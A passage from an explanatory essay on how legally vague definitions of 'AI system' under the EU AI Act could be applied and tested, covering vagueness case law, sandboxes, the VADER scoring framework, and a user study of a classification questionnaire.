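A flexible definition lets judges and officials deal sensibly with new software, but the first company to receive an unexpected decision could not have known it in advance. Holmes thought people should have fair warning of what a criminal law covers. American courts have since developed this idea into a constitutional rule against unduly vague laws. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required some employers to pay the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because people would have to guess what it meant.

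Repeated disagreement among judges can count as evidence that a law is vague. A federal law gave much longer sentences to people with three earlier violent felonies, and it counted as violent any crime that involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Supreme Court tried four times in four years to say which crimes qualified under that clause. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Court struck the clause down, partly because neither it nor the lower courts had found a consistent method.

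Few AI definitions are likely to be struck down for vagueness. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties, because companies can take advice and ask the regulator what a rule means. The company also couldn't object that the law was unclear as applied to others, because the law plainly covered some of its own goods. By that reasoning, a company that sells a chatbot would have a weak case against a vague definition of AI, and a lender that uses logistic regression would have a stronger one.

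EU law also requires rules to be reasonably clear, but companies can be fined even if they relied on official advice. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company that had broken competition law couldn't avoid a fine on the ground that its lawyers, or a national authority, had told it that its conduct was lawful. Under the AI Act, authorities must at least consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

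### Getting an answer in advance

Customs law has a better procedure than AI law for doubtful cases. An importer in the EU can ask how officials will classify a product and receive a decision that binds customs authorities in every member state, normally for three years. The AI Act has no general procedure of this kind for Article 3(1). If it did, and authorities published their answers without the companies' names, later applicants could compare their software with decided cases. The procedure would also reveal some of the hidden cases, although only companies that expected a favourable or at least a useful answer would ask.

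Regulatory sandboxes come closest to giving companies a ruling in advance. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, national authorities set up programmes in which companies develop and test AI systems under supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for any damage. Sandboxes are more useful to a start-up that knows it is building AI and wants to know which duties apply than to a bank that wants confirmation that its thirty-year-old formula isn't an AI system.

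A safe harbour is a stated set of conditions that keeps a company out of legal trouble if it meets them. The supervisors who doubted that regression belonged in the high-risk class proposed something similar, an exemption for simple, supervised models. Lenders would design their systems to qualify for such an exemption, so its conditions should require a formula that applicants can see and understand.

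Protecting those who relied on earlier official guidance is a narrower remedy, and it fits the problem of late rulings better. Under the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, an American employer who followed a written interpretation by the federal wage authority in good faith has a defence even if a court later rejects the interpretation. A similar rule for AI would let the Court of Justice decide that regression is covered without punishing lenders who had relied on the guidelines. However, applicants whom the scorer refused in the meantime would have had less protection than the law was meant to give them.

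Review clauses help more with future cases than with the current one. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of an AI system.

### Scoring the definitions

Whoever decides, companies need similar systems to get similar answers. One early attempt to evaluate definitions systematically was VADER, a framework that Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, proposed before the AI Act was final. It has seven premises. A definition should:

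1. avoid naming technologies that may become obsolete;
2. not favour or harm particular sectors of the market;
3. use only unambiguous technical terms;
4. use only objective terms;
5. exclude work from fields outside computing, such as statistics and engineering;
6. exclude computing that isn't AI;
7. include all AI techniques.

A definition that violates premise 2, 5 or 6 is a "critical risk", because it would regulate too much or unevenly. A definition that violates only other premises needs revision. None of the seven definitions passed.

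| Definition | Premises violated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | 5, 6, 7 | Critical risk |
| OECD, 2023 | 5, 6 | Critical risk |
| US executive order, 2023 | 5, 6, 7 | Critical risk |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2023 bill | 5, 6, 7 | Critical risk |
| EU, 2021 proposal | 5, 6 | Critical risk in the discussion, revision needed in the summary table |
| UK bill, 2023 | 4, 5, 6 | Critical risk |
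| Brazilian bill, 2023 | 7 | Revision needed |

Bezerra and colleagues argue that the OECD's 2019 wording is so broad that it includes a thermostat and the governor of a steam engine, and that the 2023 wording has the same fault. They recommend a list of techniques that only AI systems use. This seems to conflict with their first premise, since techniques go out of date. It also depends on someone already knowing which techniques are AI. For this, they rely on a computing curriculum and on Russell and Norvig's textbook, which also influenced the OECD.

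They classify a method as statistics rather than AI when the analyst assumes a particular model of how the data arose, and as AI when an algorithm finds patterns without one. They borrow this distinction from the statistician Leo Breiman, who put logistic regression in the first group and neural networks in the second. A definition could therefore get a perfect score on VADER and still leave out the simpler credit scorer. VADER measures how well a definition matches the boundaries of an academic subject, which may have little to do with whom a law is meant to protect.

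The paper doesn't show that people would apply its framework consistently either. It reports no test with independent raters, and it gives the EU proposal two different scores. By the paper's own rules the harsher score is correct, so six of the seven definitions are critical risks, not the five stated in its conclusion.

### Seventy-eight people and a questionnaire

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied people who had to apply the AI Act at work in *Self-Service or Not?*. They built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act's scope, its definition of an AI system, its prohibitions, and its high-risk and transparency rules. All participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. In the first phase, eleven people each classified a real AI project while researchers watched. The projects included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions and software that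 looks for fights in video from trains. In the second phase, 67 people used the questionnaire alone, and the researchers recorded their clicks and asked for their opinions.

Users in the first phase often found it difficult to tell whether Article 3(1) covered their system, even though most of the projects were fairly obvious examples of AI. They also had trouble with "safety component". The question about prohibited practices concerned a system's intended use, but several users considered how someone might misuse it, which often led to a wrong classification. Half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own.

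In the second phase, 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them struggled with the question of whether EU product law requires an outside body to check the system. This difficulty concerns the risk category and would remain even with a perfect definition of AI. Users opened definitions and examples most often, while only six asked for an expert's contact details. Links to the legal text were the least useful form of help.

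The study can't show how consistently people classify systems, because the participants worked on their own projects and the researchers report no rate of agreement or accuracy. The tool also paraphrased Article 3(1), so participants had to decide whether a system "infers responses rather than following only fixed rules". That question is easier to answer than one in the Act's own words, and it nearly settles whether an expert system counts as an AI system. The researchers collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines in February 2025, so later users might apply the definition better. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the guidelines still rely on an undefined term, "limited capacity".

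Earlier evidence on risk categories is consistent with the second phase's results. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, examined 106 AI systems that companies used and couldn't clearly tell whether about 40% of them were high-risk. It worked from a draft of the Act, and it included only systems it already regarded as AI, so its figure doesn't measure disagreement over the definition.

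A proper test of consistency would need to have officials in several countries classify the same systems, and report agreement on the doubtful ones separately. If two officials agree on 90 obvious systems and each toss a coin for ten doubtful ones, they will agree on about 95 out of 100. That looks excellent, although the definition has not helped them classify the doubtful systems.

The test would also have to ask whether something is an AI system before asking which duties apply. Two officials might both conclude that a chess program has no high-risk duties, one because it isn't AI and the other because chess isn't a listed use. If the test recorded only the duties, their answers would look the same. For the regression scorer, one might answer "none" and the other "high-risk" because they disagree about whether a regression infers, even if both accept that credit scoring is a listed use.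 Recording only the duties could make this look like a dispute about how dangerous credit scoring is.
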